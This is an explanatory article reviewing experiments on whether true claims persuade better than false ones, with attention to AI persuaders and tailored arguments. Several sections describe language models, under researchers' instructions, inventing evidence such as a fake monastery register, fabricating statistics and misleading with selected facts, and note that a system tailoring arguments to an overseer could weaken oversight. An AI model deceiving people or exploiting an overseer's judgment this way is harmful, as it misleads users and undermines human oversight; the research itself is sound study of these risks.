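# Does truth keep its persuasive advantage when arguments are tailored to each individual?

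## What does it mean for truth to have a persuasive advantage?

In persuasion research, the truth advantage is how much further people move toward a claim when it is true than when it is false, given persuaders of comparable skill and effort. To estimate it, researchers ask people what they believe, have a persuader argue for either a true claim or a false one, and ask again. They then compare how far people moved toward the true claims with how far they moved toward the false ones. In recent experiments the persuader is often a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

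Belief shift is the difference between a person's stated belief or answer before and after persuasion, or between people who heard the argument and similar people who did not. It is positive when it goes in the direction the persuader argued for. If someone puts the likelihood of a conspiracy at 55 out of 100, and a chatbot arguing against the conspiracy brings the figure down to 43, that is a positive shift of 12 points. Whether the person then repeats the argument to anyone else is a separate outcome, so Fay, Ransom and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion and sharing separately in *Truth over falsehood*.

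The belief that truth has an advantage is much older than the experiments. In *Areopagitica*, a 1644 appeal to the English Parliament against the licensing of books, John Milton asked who ever knew truth to lose "in a free and open encounter" with falsehood, though he conceded that truth at first sight looks "more unsightly and unplausible than many errors". In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that wrong opinions "gradually yield to fact and argument", provided that someone brings the facts and arguments before people's minds. He also thought that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge a matter that is not self-evident. He called the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that experience refutes, and thought the real advantage of a true opinion is that somebody will eventually rediscover it after each suppression. The experiments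 test a narrower idea that neither man predicted: that in one sitting, an advocate of a true claim will move a listener further than an advocate of a false claim.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives decent reasons to expect that truth has a persuasive advantage and decent reasons to expect that it doesn't. People are less gullible than often assumed, and they respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, so they should be easier to argue for. But listeners may respond just as readily to anything that sounds like a fact. A dishonest persuader, unlike one limited to real evidence, can invent whatever would be most convincing.

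### Three claims about truth winning

People who say that truth wins may mean any of three things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

People who say truth has a persuasive advantage may mean that a persuader does better with a true claim than with a false one when nobody, except perhaps the listener, argues the other side. This is the truth advantage as defined above.

People who say truth has a persuasive advantage may mean that the true side wins when a listener hears both sides. That could happen even if truth gave no advantage to someone arguing unopposed. For example, an adviser might persuade people of wrong answers as easily as right ones, but support every wrong answer with a made-up figure that an informed opponent could quickly expose. Truth could also have an advantage when unopposed but lose it in debate, if the false side had short, neat objections to the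 true case and the answers to them were long and technical. Mill put his hopes in debate, but he thought it benefited the "calmer and more disinterested bystander" and often made partisans more sectarian.

Or they may mean that an AI system trained to win arguments will learn to be honest. Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, so if honest arguments more often persuade whoever gives the reward, training should push the model toward honesty. AI safety via debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposing answers and a judge picks the winner, relies on a similar assumption. An average advantage for truth would not be enough to ensure honesty, because training favours whatever wins, including the unusual false argument that works on a particular judge. Training can also produce dishonesty that doesn't help the model win. *The Levers of Political Persuasion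 with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that under the conditions its researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, against an average of 5.6, and that 29.7% of those claims were inaccurate. Yet across the whole study, inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of the model producing as many facts as it could.

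The answer matters for AI oversight because people increasingly have to judge work by AI systems that they cannot check step by step, and the system's own explanation may be most of the evidence they have. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that many of the risks depend on human judgment, because an unreliable system, or one with goals of its own, does harm to the extent that people adopt its conclusions or act on its advice. If true explanations persuade better than false ones, the overseer's judgment gives some protection. A system that could work out what a particular overseer finds convincing might weaken that protection.

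### How tailoring changes the advantage

Tailoring means fitting an argument to an individual. The idea is well established in health communication, where *The State of Digital Interventions for Demand Generation* quotes a definition of tailoring as "communications individualized for their receivers", in the expectation of larger effects. *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication* distinguishes tailoring from targeting, which aims a message at a subgroup with something in common. For example, a leaflet for smokers over sixty is targeted, while a letter that addresses one smoker's own reason for not quitting is tailored.

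Arguments can be tailored in two ways. Profile tailoring uses facts known in advance, such as a person's age, politics or personality. Conversational tailoring responds to what the person says during the exchange. A fixed text can use only profile tailoring. A live conversation nearly always includes some conversational tailoring, whether or not the experimenter wants it, because the persuader has to respond to the listener. This makes the effect of conversational tailoring hard to isolate.

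The tailoring gain is how much more a tailored argument shifts belief than an untailored argument for the same claim. Measuring it requires testing both versions, but *The State of Digital Interventions for Demand Generation* reports that many health studies assumed the benefit and very few measured it. The gain can also be negative. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals fitted to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones.

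Now write T for the belief shift that an untailored argument produces when the claim is true, and F for the shift when the claim is false. The truth advantage is T − F. Tailor both arguments, and let t and f be the tailoring gains for the true claim and the false claim. The advantage becomes

(T + t) − (F + f) = (T − F) + (t − f)

so tailoring changes the truth advantage by t − f. Some invented numbers, in points of belief shift, show how this plays out.

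| | Shift, true claim | Shift, false claim | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tailoring | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Gains of 2 (true) and 6 (false) | 14 | 15 | −1 |
| Gains of 6 (true) and 6 (false) | 18 | 15 | 3 |

If tailoring adds 6 points to both claims, people are persuaded more but the truth advantage stays at 3. If it adds 2 points to the true claim and 6 to the false one, the average gain is smaller and the advantage falls to −1, so the false claim becomes the more persuasive one. The advantage would also fall to −1 if tailoring took 2 points from the true claim and added 2 to the false one, even though the average gain would be zero. An experiment can therefore show whether tailoring works on average without determining t − f.

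Estimating t − f requires four groups of participants, who see either true or false claims, with or without tailoring. For the same total number of participants, split evenly among the groups, the standard error (the usual measure of random uncertainty) of t − f is twice that of a difference between two groups. Detecting a t − f of 4 points therefore takes about four times as many participants as detecting a truth advantage of 4 points. A study that finds no significant difference between t and f may have been too small to detect one.

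### What can imitate or hide an advantage

To tell whether persuasion moves people toward the truth, researchers need to know the right answers, and much of the research on persuasion concerns political opinions, which have no verifiable answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) instead used a two-option quiz with verifiable answers and randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong option on each question. The same question therefore produced a true claim for some listeners and a false claim for others, so the two sets of claims did not differ in topic. Costello and colleagues studied conspiracy theories, where the right answers are a little less certain. Their automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories false and 2% true.

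When a question has a known answer, listeners may already know it. Some would choose correctly without help, so counting everyone who ends up on the persuader's side gives the truthful persuader credit for them. Liu and colleagues had a separate group take the quiz alone, so that they could compare accuracy on the same questions with and without a persuader. Jones and colleagues calculated a baseline from listeners' confidence, for conversations in which the persuader argued against the listener's first answer. They took the probability of switching by chance to be (1 − c)/2, where c is the listener's confidence in that answer, from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. A pure guesser would switch half the time, someone 20% confident 40% of the time, and someone certain never.

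Costello and colleagues dealt with prior belief at the start, by asking each participant for a conspiracy theory that he or she was unsure about. The people who heard the case for a theory and the people who heard the case against it then both began near the middle of the scale, and did not differ in all the ways that believers differ from sceptics. This is a clean comparison, though it has a cost. Someone with no firm view may also lack the knowledge to catch a bad argument, and a truth advantage that depended on such knowledge would not show up. (Jones and colleagues did find an advantage that grew with the listener's confidence.)

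Comparing the average effects of true and false arguments can also mislead when more people already accept the true claim. Suppose 80 people in 100 already accept a true claim and 20 in 100 accept a false one. An argument for the true claim persuades 10 of the 20 who remain, and an argument for the false claim persuades 20 of the 80 who remain. The true argument persuaded half of the people it could still persuade and the false argument only a quarter, yet acceptance of the true claim rose by 10 percentage points and acceptance of the false claim by 20. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, discuss this problem for partisan news and voting. They use the share of people persuaded among those who didn't already agree, called the persuasion rate, because the average effect can make a strong message look weak when most of its audience already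 agrees. Even this rate may compare different sorts of listener, since the last few people to reject a well-known truth may be unusually stubborn.

The same crowding can distort t − f. If an untailored argument already brings 95% of listeners to the true answer and 60% to the false one, then t cannot exceed 5 percentage points, while f could reach 40. Tailoring could then seem to favour falsehood merely because few listeners were left to persuade of the truth.

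The persuader's willingness to lie is harder to deal with. A persuader who argues half-heartedly for false claims produces the same results as a listener who sees through them, so reluctance can look like a truth advantage. Language models do show this reluctance. When a model in the experiments of Jones and colleagues gave up its assigned position, that position was almost always the false one, and Costello and colleagues found that leading models differ greatly in how readily they will mislead. A persuader who lies freely can instead hide a truth advantage by inventing evidence to make up for the poor evidence on the false side. Counting lies does not fully measure this willingness, because a persuader can also mislead by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

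Jones and colleagues warn that trying to fix the problem of persuaders giving up by dropping those conversations can bias the results. A model may concede because the listener understood the subject and kept pressing, so excluding that conversation removes some of the resistance to falsehood that the experiment was meant to detect. To measure how well listeners resist falsehood, researchers need a persuader that does not give up. If they instead want to know what people will believe after talking to a particular model, they should keep its concessions and refusals in the data.

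## Do true messages persuade better when everyone reads the same text?

Static messages are the simplest place to look for a truth advantage, because every reader sees the same words and the writer cannot back down when a reader objects. Fay and colleagues looked for one in four experiments with 4,607 participants in total. In the first two, which they called a persuasion game, writers tried to convince other people of a claim with a short message. In the other two, an attention game, writers tried to catch as much attention as possible.

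In the first and third experiments described in *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* (Setionago, 2026), people wrote the messages. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, wrote them in the second and fourth. Some writers had to use information they believed to be true, others had to use information they believed to be false, and the rest could write what they liked. A separate, large group then rated every message for truthfulness, persuasiveness, emotional tone and how likely they would be to share it.

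In all four experiments, the messages written to be true moved readers further toward the claim than those written to be false. The false messages often left readers believing the claim less than before. GPT-3.5's messages did better than people's, especially when it was instructed to be truthful. Persuasion depended most on whether a message seemed true. Readers were also more willing to share the true messages, though sharing depended mostly on positive emotion and on whether the message encouraged social interaction. In the attention game, writers who were free to write what they liked were slightly less truthful, but their messages got no more engagement or sharing.

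Fay and colleagues ended the abstract of their preprint, *Truth Wins*, by saying that "in the marketplace of ideas, truth wins", but in the journal version they said only that truth has "a competitive edge".

### Writing something false and arguing for something false

The instructions to the writers concerned the information in the message, whereas the truth advantage concerns the claim that the message supports. A good argument for a false claim need not contain much false information. A writer who has to argue that regular walking lowers blood pressure, which is true, but may use only false information might say that a single walk cures high blood pressure for life. A reader who finds this ridiculous may then doubt that regular walking lowers blood pressure at all. Someone arguing that walking is bad for blood pressure would probably do best to open with a true fact, that blood pressure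 goes up during exercise, and leave out what happens over the following months. An instruction to use false information rules that argument out. So the false messages in these experiments probably understate how persuasive a capable advocate of a false claim could be.

The writers who were given no instruction about truth were more like real advocates, and readers rated their messages nearly as truthful as those of writers who had to be accurate. Fay and colleagues take this as evidence that people are "predisposed to the truth". But a writer who can support a claim honestly has little reason to make anything up, so we learn little about what people do when the facts are against them.

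If messages persuade by seeming true, then truth helps only as far as readers can recognise it, which they often can. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles covering 194,438 participants from 40 countries, and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. People were also better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, so they erred toward scepticism. However, the false items were stories that fact-checkers had singled out, and these may be easier to recognise than falsehoods carefully written to be believable.

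Better writing can also make a message seem truer without changing its accuracy. *Persuasive messages written by generative AI are easier to read* reports that people judged GPT-4o's persuasive messages more likely to be true than those by lay writers. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 participants rated false tweets as true more often when GPT-3 had written them than when people had.

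### Senders overestimate how believable the truth is

People seem to expect a much larger truth advantage than they get. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) asked 1,011 Americans to imagine someone making the same statement truthfully or as a lie. When a guest tells a friend that dinner was good, respondents thought the friend would believe it 98% of the time if it was true and 71% of the time if it was a lie. When a seller says that no dog has been in the car, they expected the statement to be believed 46% of the time if it was true and 27% of the time if it was a lie.

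They then tested this belief with 100 students, each of whom recorded two 30-second videos. In one, the student described a real story from the front page of the *New York Times*. In the other, the student looked at a blank screen and made up a story. Students earned $10 if a viewer believed the video, whether it was true or false. The viewers knew that half the videos were false and earned money for guessing correctly. The students expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones, an advantage of 16 percentage points for the true videos. Viewers actually believed 56% and 52%, an advantage of 4 points.

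Their judgment of individual videos was little better. Students who expected more viewers to believe their true video did persuade somewhat more of them, but students' expectations for their false videos were unrelated to how many viewers believed those videos.

These viewers watched short summaries of unfamiliar news stories, which gave them few clues to whether the stories were real. Believing that a speaker is sincere is also not quite the same as coming to agree more with a claim. Readers of an argument can compare it with what they already know, which may be why Fay and colleagues found a clear advantage for true messages and Gneezy and Serra-Garcia found hardly any. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's students were also trying to make the false version believable, whereas Fay and colleagues' writers had to use false information whether or not it helped.

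In a third experiment, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia let 276 students choose whether to make a true video or a false one. They varied how much students were paid for a false video and whether students were paid only if they were believed. The table shows how many chose to make a true one.

| Pay for a true video / a false video | Paid only if a viewer believes it | Paid either way |
|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | 94% | 90% |
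| $10 / $20 | 67% | 18% |

When lying paid double, most students still told the truth if they had to persuade someone, but few did if the money was guaranteed. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia infer that people tell the truth partly because they think it is more persuasive. This could explain why Fay and colleagues' unconstrained writers stayed close to the truth. If so, their honesty is not evidence that honesty persuades better.

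The evidence that people overestimate how persuasive the truth is is much better than the evidence that this keeps them honest, which is weaker than the table suggests. When pay was guaranteed, lying earned students an extra $10. When pay depended on persuasion, a student with average beliefs would expect $6.70 from a true video and $10.20 from a false one, a gain of only $3.50 from lying. Had the students known the real rates of belief, the expected gain would have been $4.80. Their overconfidence in the truth therefore accounts for $1.30 of the $6.50 difference between the two incentives. Most of the rest arises because liars risked not being believed and so not being paid.

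### Earlier experiments in which deception did better

Two experiments from 2024 seemed to show that deceptive AI persuades better than honest AI. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, Anthropic collected arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on subjects such as online content moderation and the ethics of space exploration. Readers rated their support for a claim on a seven-point scale before and after reading an argument for it. Anthropic gave its Claude models four prompts, and the one that allowed them to make up facts, statistics and sources produced the most persuasive arguments overall.

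Anthropic's prompt allowed falsehoods, while Fay and colleagues' instruction required them, so the two results may not conflict even though they look opposite. A model allowed to lie can use a real fact where there is a good one and invent something where there isn't. The claims in Anthropic's experiment were also matters of opinion, so it could show that fabrication helps an argument, but not whether false claims persuade better or worse than true ones.

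As a control, Anthropic had Claude 2 argue against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and readers hardly changed their minds. But the readers already knew the answers, and Anthropic included no comparable arguments for true claims that readers doubted.

A year later, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found no separate link between inaccuracy and persuasion, which makes it less likely that the lies themselves persuaded people. The fabricating prompt may have worked because a model that can invent evidence can always supply more.

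In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 1,192 Americans to rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then told them, rightly or wrongly, whether each statement was true, and they could revise their ratings. About half the participants also saw an explanation that GPT-3 had written. Without an explanation, a wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. A deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones.

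The comparison with honest explanations, which the researchers had not preregistered, is biased toward deception. The researchers measured how far a rating moved in either direction. Someone who first rates a true headline 4 can go up by only 1 point after an honest explanation but down by 3 after a deceptive one. If people start out roughly right, as Pfänder and Altay's review suggests they do, deceptive explanations will appear more persuasive even when readers find both kinds equally convincing. Liu and colleagues' later quiz experiment avoids this problem by including an unaided comparison group.

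The researchers also chose the explanations with care. They generated five honest and five deceptive ones for each statement, ranked them, checked them by hand and kept one of each, so readers saw GPT-3's better efforts on both sides. The checks were not perfect. For one trivia item, they counted it as true that the black box in a plane is black, and labelled as deceptive an explanation that it is bright orange. Flight recorders really are bright orange. (The results above are for headlines, so this mistake does not affect them.)

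Danry and colleagues also found that readers believed a false headline less, by 0.35 points, when the deceptive explanation for it was logically invalid, meaning that the verdict would not follow even if the explanation were true. This could give truth an advantage, because a valid argument that starts from true statements must have a true conclusion. Anyone who argues deductively for a false conclusion therefore has to include either a false statement, which the reader may recognise, or a faulty step, which a careful reader can spot without knowing the facts.

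### Misleading people with true statements

Most everyday arguments are not deductive, however, so a writer or chatbot can mislead readers with true statements instead of false ones. Those statements can even give the conclusion some real support, as long as the message leaves out the facts that would overturn it.

In *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) used language models to write articles that took either a positive or a negative angle on a subject. Within each angle, some articles used selected facts from mainstream media accounts, some exaggerated, and some fabricated. In a randomised experiment, the lies had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions, but no larger than the effect of the selected facts.

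Allen and colleagues found that a writer who wants to distort the picture loses nothing by sticking to facts. The articles made of selected facts were slanted too. A positive article and a negative article about the same subject can both be accurate in every sentence, but if they push readers in opposite directions, at least one group ends up with a distorted picture. The experiment was about feelings and opinions, so it cannot show whether true conclusions beat false ones.

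The result also limits what we can conclude from Fay and colleagues' experiments. Readers turned against messages that seemed false, which should discourage persuaders from telling obvious lies but not from selecting true facts, because a selective text may contain nothing that seems false.

### When persuasive style hurts true messages

The style of a message can shrink the truth advantage even when the facts stay the same. Nohlen (2026), in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, showed 5,121 people in five European countries true and false statements about climate change and tested seven techniques, including name-calling and loaded language. Overall, the techniques reduced agreement, mainly with the true statements. Name-calling reduced agreement with both true and false statements, but appeals to authority and black-and-white reasoning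 helped the false statements relative to the true ones. Similarly, Vijaykumar (2026), in *The clickbait paradox*, had 203 adults rate mock social media posts and found that clickbait made posts seem less true, especially when they were accurate.

Part of this may again be due to readers' initial beliefs. If they already reject a false statement, a clumsy technique can't lower their agreement much further. Even so, overselling a true claim can evidently make it less persuasive.

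### What static messages can establish

With a fixed text, researchers can change one thing and leave the rest alone. Allen and colleagues could replace selected facts with fabrications and see whether readers responded differently, which is much harder in a conversation, where every reply depends on the one before. The same method could measure the truth advantage directly. Researchers would give writers either the right or the wrong answer to the same question, pay them to persuade, let them mix facts and inventions as they liked, and show the results to undecided readers. None of these experiments combines all of those features, so the best-supported conclusion is only that readers resist messages that seem false to them, which helps true messages when readers can notice the falsehood in false ones.

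A static message also has to give readers something to judge if truth is to have an advantage. Jones and colleagues found no truth advantage for bare hints of the form "the correct answer is A", which contain no argument to assess. Even when a longer text does contain an argument, a reader who notices something odd can't ask about it. Asking might expose a false argument, or it might give the persuader a chance to repair it.

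## Does truth win in live conversation about questions with known answers?

Liu and colleagues let listeners question the persuader in their quiz experiment, which is also reported in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* by Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025). The 1,242 participants, all Americans recruited online, were either quiz takers or persuaders. Each quiz taker answered ten questions. About a fifth of the quiz takers worked alone, and the rest chatted with a persuader for two or three minutes per question. The persuader was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer.

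Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human partners earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee. Claude's instructions described the quiz as a game that its partner had agreed to and in which lying was fine.

Some questions were general knowledge, and some paired a real answer with an invented one (did the Incas or the "Shiamesh" lack a written language?). Others were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. In one conversation, Claude had to argue that Luther was the first name of the man who began the Reformation. When the quiz taker asked which historical documents supported this, Claude invented a monastery register in Erfurt that listed him as "Brother Luther".

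### One set of results, three verdicts

People chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. Most of this 43-point gap has nothing to do with persuasion, because quiz takers who worked alone chose the right answer 70.2% of the time. If Claude had sent only blank messages, people's answers would still have matched Claude's side about 70% of the time when it was right and about 30% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of 40 points.

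A more informative measure is how far the persuaders moved accuracy from 70.2%, the level among people who worked alone. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, it rose to 78.0% and fell to 62.4%. The table gives these shifts on three scales. The second row divides each shift by the largest possible shift in that direction, which was 29.8 points upwards and 70.2 points downwards. The third row uses odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, which were about 2.4 among people who worked alone.

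| | Claude, right answer | Claude, wrong answer | Humans, right answer | Humans, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy (points) | +12.2 | −15.1 | +7.8 | −7.8 |
| Share of the available room | 41% | 22% | 26% | 11% |
| Change in odds of being right | ×2.0 | ÷1.9 | ×1.5 | ÷1.4 |

Measured in points, Claude was slightly more persuasive with falsehoods, by 2.9 points, and humans were equally persuasive with both. Claude's difference could easily be chance, because a rough calculation from the spread of scores puts its standard error at about 3 points. Measured as a share of the available room, both kinds of persuader were about twice as effective with the truth. Measured in odds, truth and falsehood were nearly equally persuasive.

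The second row is the persuasion rate, which seems the fairest of the three. But it counts everyone with the right answer as equally open to a false argument, though some know the answer and others guessed it. Suppose that 40 people in 100 know the answer and won't give it up, and the other 60 guess, half of them correctly. Together they would score 70%, like the quiz takers who worked alone. A true argument could then win over only the 30 who guessed wrong, and a false argument only the 30 who guessed right. Claude's gain of 12.2 points would be about 41% of those who guessed wrong, and its loss of 15.1 points about 50% of those who guessed right, so the false arguments would have done a little better among people who didn't know the answer.

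These assumptions are too simple, since some people surely do give up things they know. But they show that the truth advantage in the second row could come entirely from people who knew the answer before the conversation began. Knowing the answer does protect people against a dishonest adviser, but an advantage that comes from prior knowledge gives us no reason to think that a true argument works better on someone who doesn't know the answer.

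### The choice of questions

The comparison in points also depends on which questions it includes. Twelve of the 54 questions were so easy that more than 90% of people got them right alone, which left true arguments almost no room to help. When Schoenegger and colleagues left these questions out, Claude's shifts became +15.3 points for true arguments and −10.9 for false ones, which put truth ahead. They suggest that future experiments use questions that about half of people get right.

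The forecasts cause a different problem. The 88.6% of people who followed Claude to the right answer and the 82.4% who were accurate should be the same people, but nobody knew the answers to the forecasts at the time. The researchers gave persuaders the trend over the previous two weeks, and counted quiz takers as following a truthful persuader if they went with the trend. They scored accuracy two weeks later, using what had happened. The trend held for 14 of the 18 forecasts. On the other four, a "truthful" persuader argued for an answer that turned out to be wrong.

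Without the forecasts, Claude's true arguments raised accuracy by about 14 points from a starting level of about 80%, and its false arguments lowered it by about 19 points. Falsehood's lead in points is larger than when the forecasts are included, but truth is now ahead in odds. True arguments multiplied the odds of a correct answer by roughly 3.9, because they cut errors from about one in five to one in seventeen, while false arguments divided the odds by roughly 2.7.

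In a follow-up with 559 new participants, the researchers replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3, and the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracies. People who worked alone got 75.3% right. DeepSeek raised this by 8.3 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued for a wrong one. Falsehood also had the larger effect on the odds of a right answer, dividing them by 2.2, while truth multiplied them by 1.7. Truth had the larger effect only as a share of the possible change in accuracy, with 34% of the possible gain against 23% of the possible loss.

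Truth therefore has a consistent advantage on only one scale, where what people already knew counts in its favor. The quiz is good evidence that a persuasive model can mislead people about as easily as it can inform them, but it does little to show whether truth has an advantage among the undecided.

### Does a better persuader gain more from lying?

Claude beat the human persuaders by 3.5 points when both argued for right answers and by 10.3 points when both argued for wrong ones. People already followed human persuaders to the right answer 85.1% of the time, which left Claude little to gain, so the difference between the two margins doesn't show that skill helps a liar more than an honest adviser.

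Schoenegger and colleagues checked this by dropping the easiest questions and adjusting for the difficulty of the rest. After these adjustments, the odds of successful persuasion were 1.54 times as high with Claude as with a human persuader for right answers, and 1.64 times as high for wrong ones. Claude's greater skill therefore seems to have helped arguments for right and wrong answers about equally.

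Some of that skill may have been a matter of style. Claude wrote about 70 words where humans wrote 14, hedged less, and more often used words like "absolutely" and "completely". The use of such words statistically accounted for part of Claude's lead, though the researchers did not vary it experimentally. A persuader can sound certain whether or not a claim is true, which would explain why the benefit was so similar for true and false claims. The lead over humans has probably grown since 2024. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled persuaders.

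### Harder questions, and advisers who disagree

Jones and colleagues avoided most of the trouble with scales. They wrote 30 two-option questions, mostly in physics, probability and logic, that people get right only about half the time. One example is which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (it moves forward). They also concentrated on conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the listener's first answer, so we can directly compare how many listeners switched when the adviser was right and when the adviser was wrong.

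In the first of four experiments, 123 students each discussed five questions with an AI adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was allowed to lie. For the first four questions, the adviser was always right ("helpful"), right half the time ("mixed") or always wrong ("unhelpful"). Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the student and was right or wrong at random.

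In this last conversation, the adviser persuaded 76% of students when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. The difference is not significant, though the researchers had expected true claims to do better. With only about 60 students on each side, the result is compatible with anything from an advantage of about 8 points for truth to one of about 20 points for falsehood. It does rule out a large advantage for truth under these conditions.

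Those conditions put the truth at a disadvantage, however. The last conversation was always about the question that the student felt least sure of, with an average confidence of only 21%. The adviser did much better with the truth in the first conversation, which was about a question the student felt sure of and took place before the student had any record by which to judge the adviser. The fourth experiment therefore used only questions that people felt sure about, and half of their answers were wrong. The researchers recruited adults online and gave each a human adviser or GPT-5.

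| Conversations in which the adviser disagreed | Listener's average confidence | Switched when the adviser was right | Switched when the adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, last conversation | 21% | 76% | 82% |
| Experiments 1 and 2, first conversation | about 90% | 84% | 57% |
| Experiment 4, last conversation, human adviser | about 90% | 65% | 33% |
| Experiment 4, last conversation, GPT-5 | about 90% | 78% | 63% |
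| All suitable conversations with AI advisers | 65% | 81% | 71% |

The last row pools 677 conversations from all four experiments, excluding those in which the adviser's honesty on the question was tied to its record. The overall truth advantage of 10 points is statistically significant, but the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance.

In the fourth experiment, truth's advantage was 32 points for human advisers and 15 for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The difference between the two was not significant either, so it doesn't establish that truth matters less as persuaders become more skilled. The quiz results count slightly against that idea, since Claude's lead over humans was about the same on both sides.

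The human advisers had answered all the questions before arguing about them, so Jones and colleagues could see how the advisers' own opinions affected persuasion. When advisers argued for their original answer, 56% of listeners switched to a true claim and 43% to a false one. When advisers argued against their original answer, 74% switched to a true claim and 26% to a false one. The researchers suggest that people may find it hard to argue well for something they believe is false.

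That explains the 26% but not the 74%, since advisers who argued for the right answer after first getting the question wrong did best of all. Another possible explanation is that the questions differed. In these cases the adviser and the listener had given the same first answer. If both had independently got a question right, the truth may have been easy to see and hard to argue against, so falsehoods would have a low success rate even if the adviser had no trouble lying.

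### Why confidence matters

The truth advantage was much larger when listeners were more confident in their first answer. In the pooled conversations with AI advisers, the estimated advantage was about 1 point for listeners who were 50% confident and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident.

People who were more confident in their first answer resisted the adviser more, but mainly when that answer was right. The estimated chance of giving up a correct answer for a false one fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. For people whose first answer was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to the truth fell only from 83% to 77%.

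Confidence can't fully explain why people who were sure and right held up better than people who were sure and wrong, because it was almost as common among people who were wrong. About 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were incorrect. A more likely explanation is that people who are sure and right often have a reason that holds up when someone challenges it. For example, one question was when a sourdough starter that doubles every day and fills its jar on day 10 had filled half the jar. Someone who says day 9, because the starter had one doubling left, can repeat that reason whatever the adviser says. Someone who is sure that it was day 5 has only divided ten by two, and the adviser can show them the mistake in one sentence.

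The researchers also asked students in the first three experiments how much they had studied physics, logic and probability. Those who reported more study were more accurate at the start but no better at resisting persuasion. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thinking did resist more. The differences were modest, but they fit the idea that resistance depends on working through the argument.

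Most of the low-confidence cases came from last conversations and many of the high-confidence ones from first conversations, so something else that changes over a session might have produced the pattern. Confidence, or the knowledge behind it, is still the best explanation, because confidence also predicted a larger truth advantage within the first conversations alone, and the fourth experiment found a truth advantage in last conversations when listeners were sure.

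If so, the advantage is smallest when people are unsure, which is when they most need it and usually ask for advice. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers.

### When the persuader gives up

Truth also looks more persuasive when a model stops defending a false claim partway through a conversation. Models conceded in 8.0% of the conversations where they had to defend a falsehood, but in only 1 of the 1,467 where they had to defend a truth. When a model conceded, its success rate in disagreements fell from 71% to 8%.

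The sourdough question alone accounted for 48% of the concessions, and models that had to argue for day 5 conceded 54% of the time. By contrast, 11 of the 30 questions produced no concessions. Some falsehoods are apparently much harder to defend consistently than others. Models defending a falsehood also conceded more often to people who had disagreed at the start (11.0% of conversations) than to people who had agreed (2.6%).

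Listeners did not win all of these concessions, though. In about a fifth of them, the model gave up its position in its first message. In 14 of the 119 conversations with a concession, it corrected someone who already agreed with the false answer. Those cases reflect something about the model's training or attention, so we can learn little from them about how well people resist falsehood.

Concessions can explain only a small part of the truth advantage. Only 12 of the 677 pooled conversations contained one. When those 12 are excluded, the advantage shrinks from 10 points to 8 and is narrowly no longer statistically significant, though it depends more strongly on confidence. GPT-5 conceded in none of its 702 conversations and still did 15 points better when arguing for the truth.

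Models may also argue better for answers they already favour, even when they follow their instructions exactly, and this is harder to rule out. The true answer is usually the one a model would give if asked, so truth would then have an advantage only as long as the model's own views were accurate. The human advisers' results are some evidence that this isn't the full explanation, because they did as well with the true answer on questions they had originally got wrong (57%) as on questions they had got right (55%).

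### What the persuaders did

Jones and colleagues had an AI model label the tactics in 3,563 conversations, after two of the researchers had labelled a sample by hand. AI advisers used mathematics and scientific principles more when they argued for the truth. When arguing for a falsehood, they made false statements in 94% of conversations and more often began by sympathising with the listener's view.

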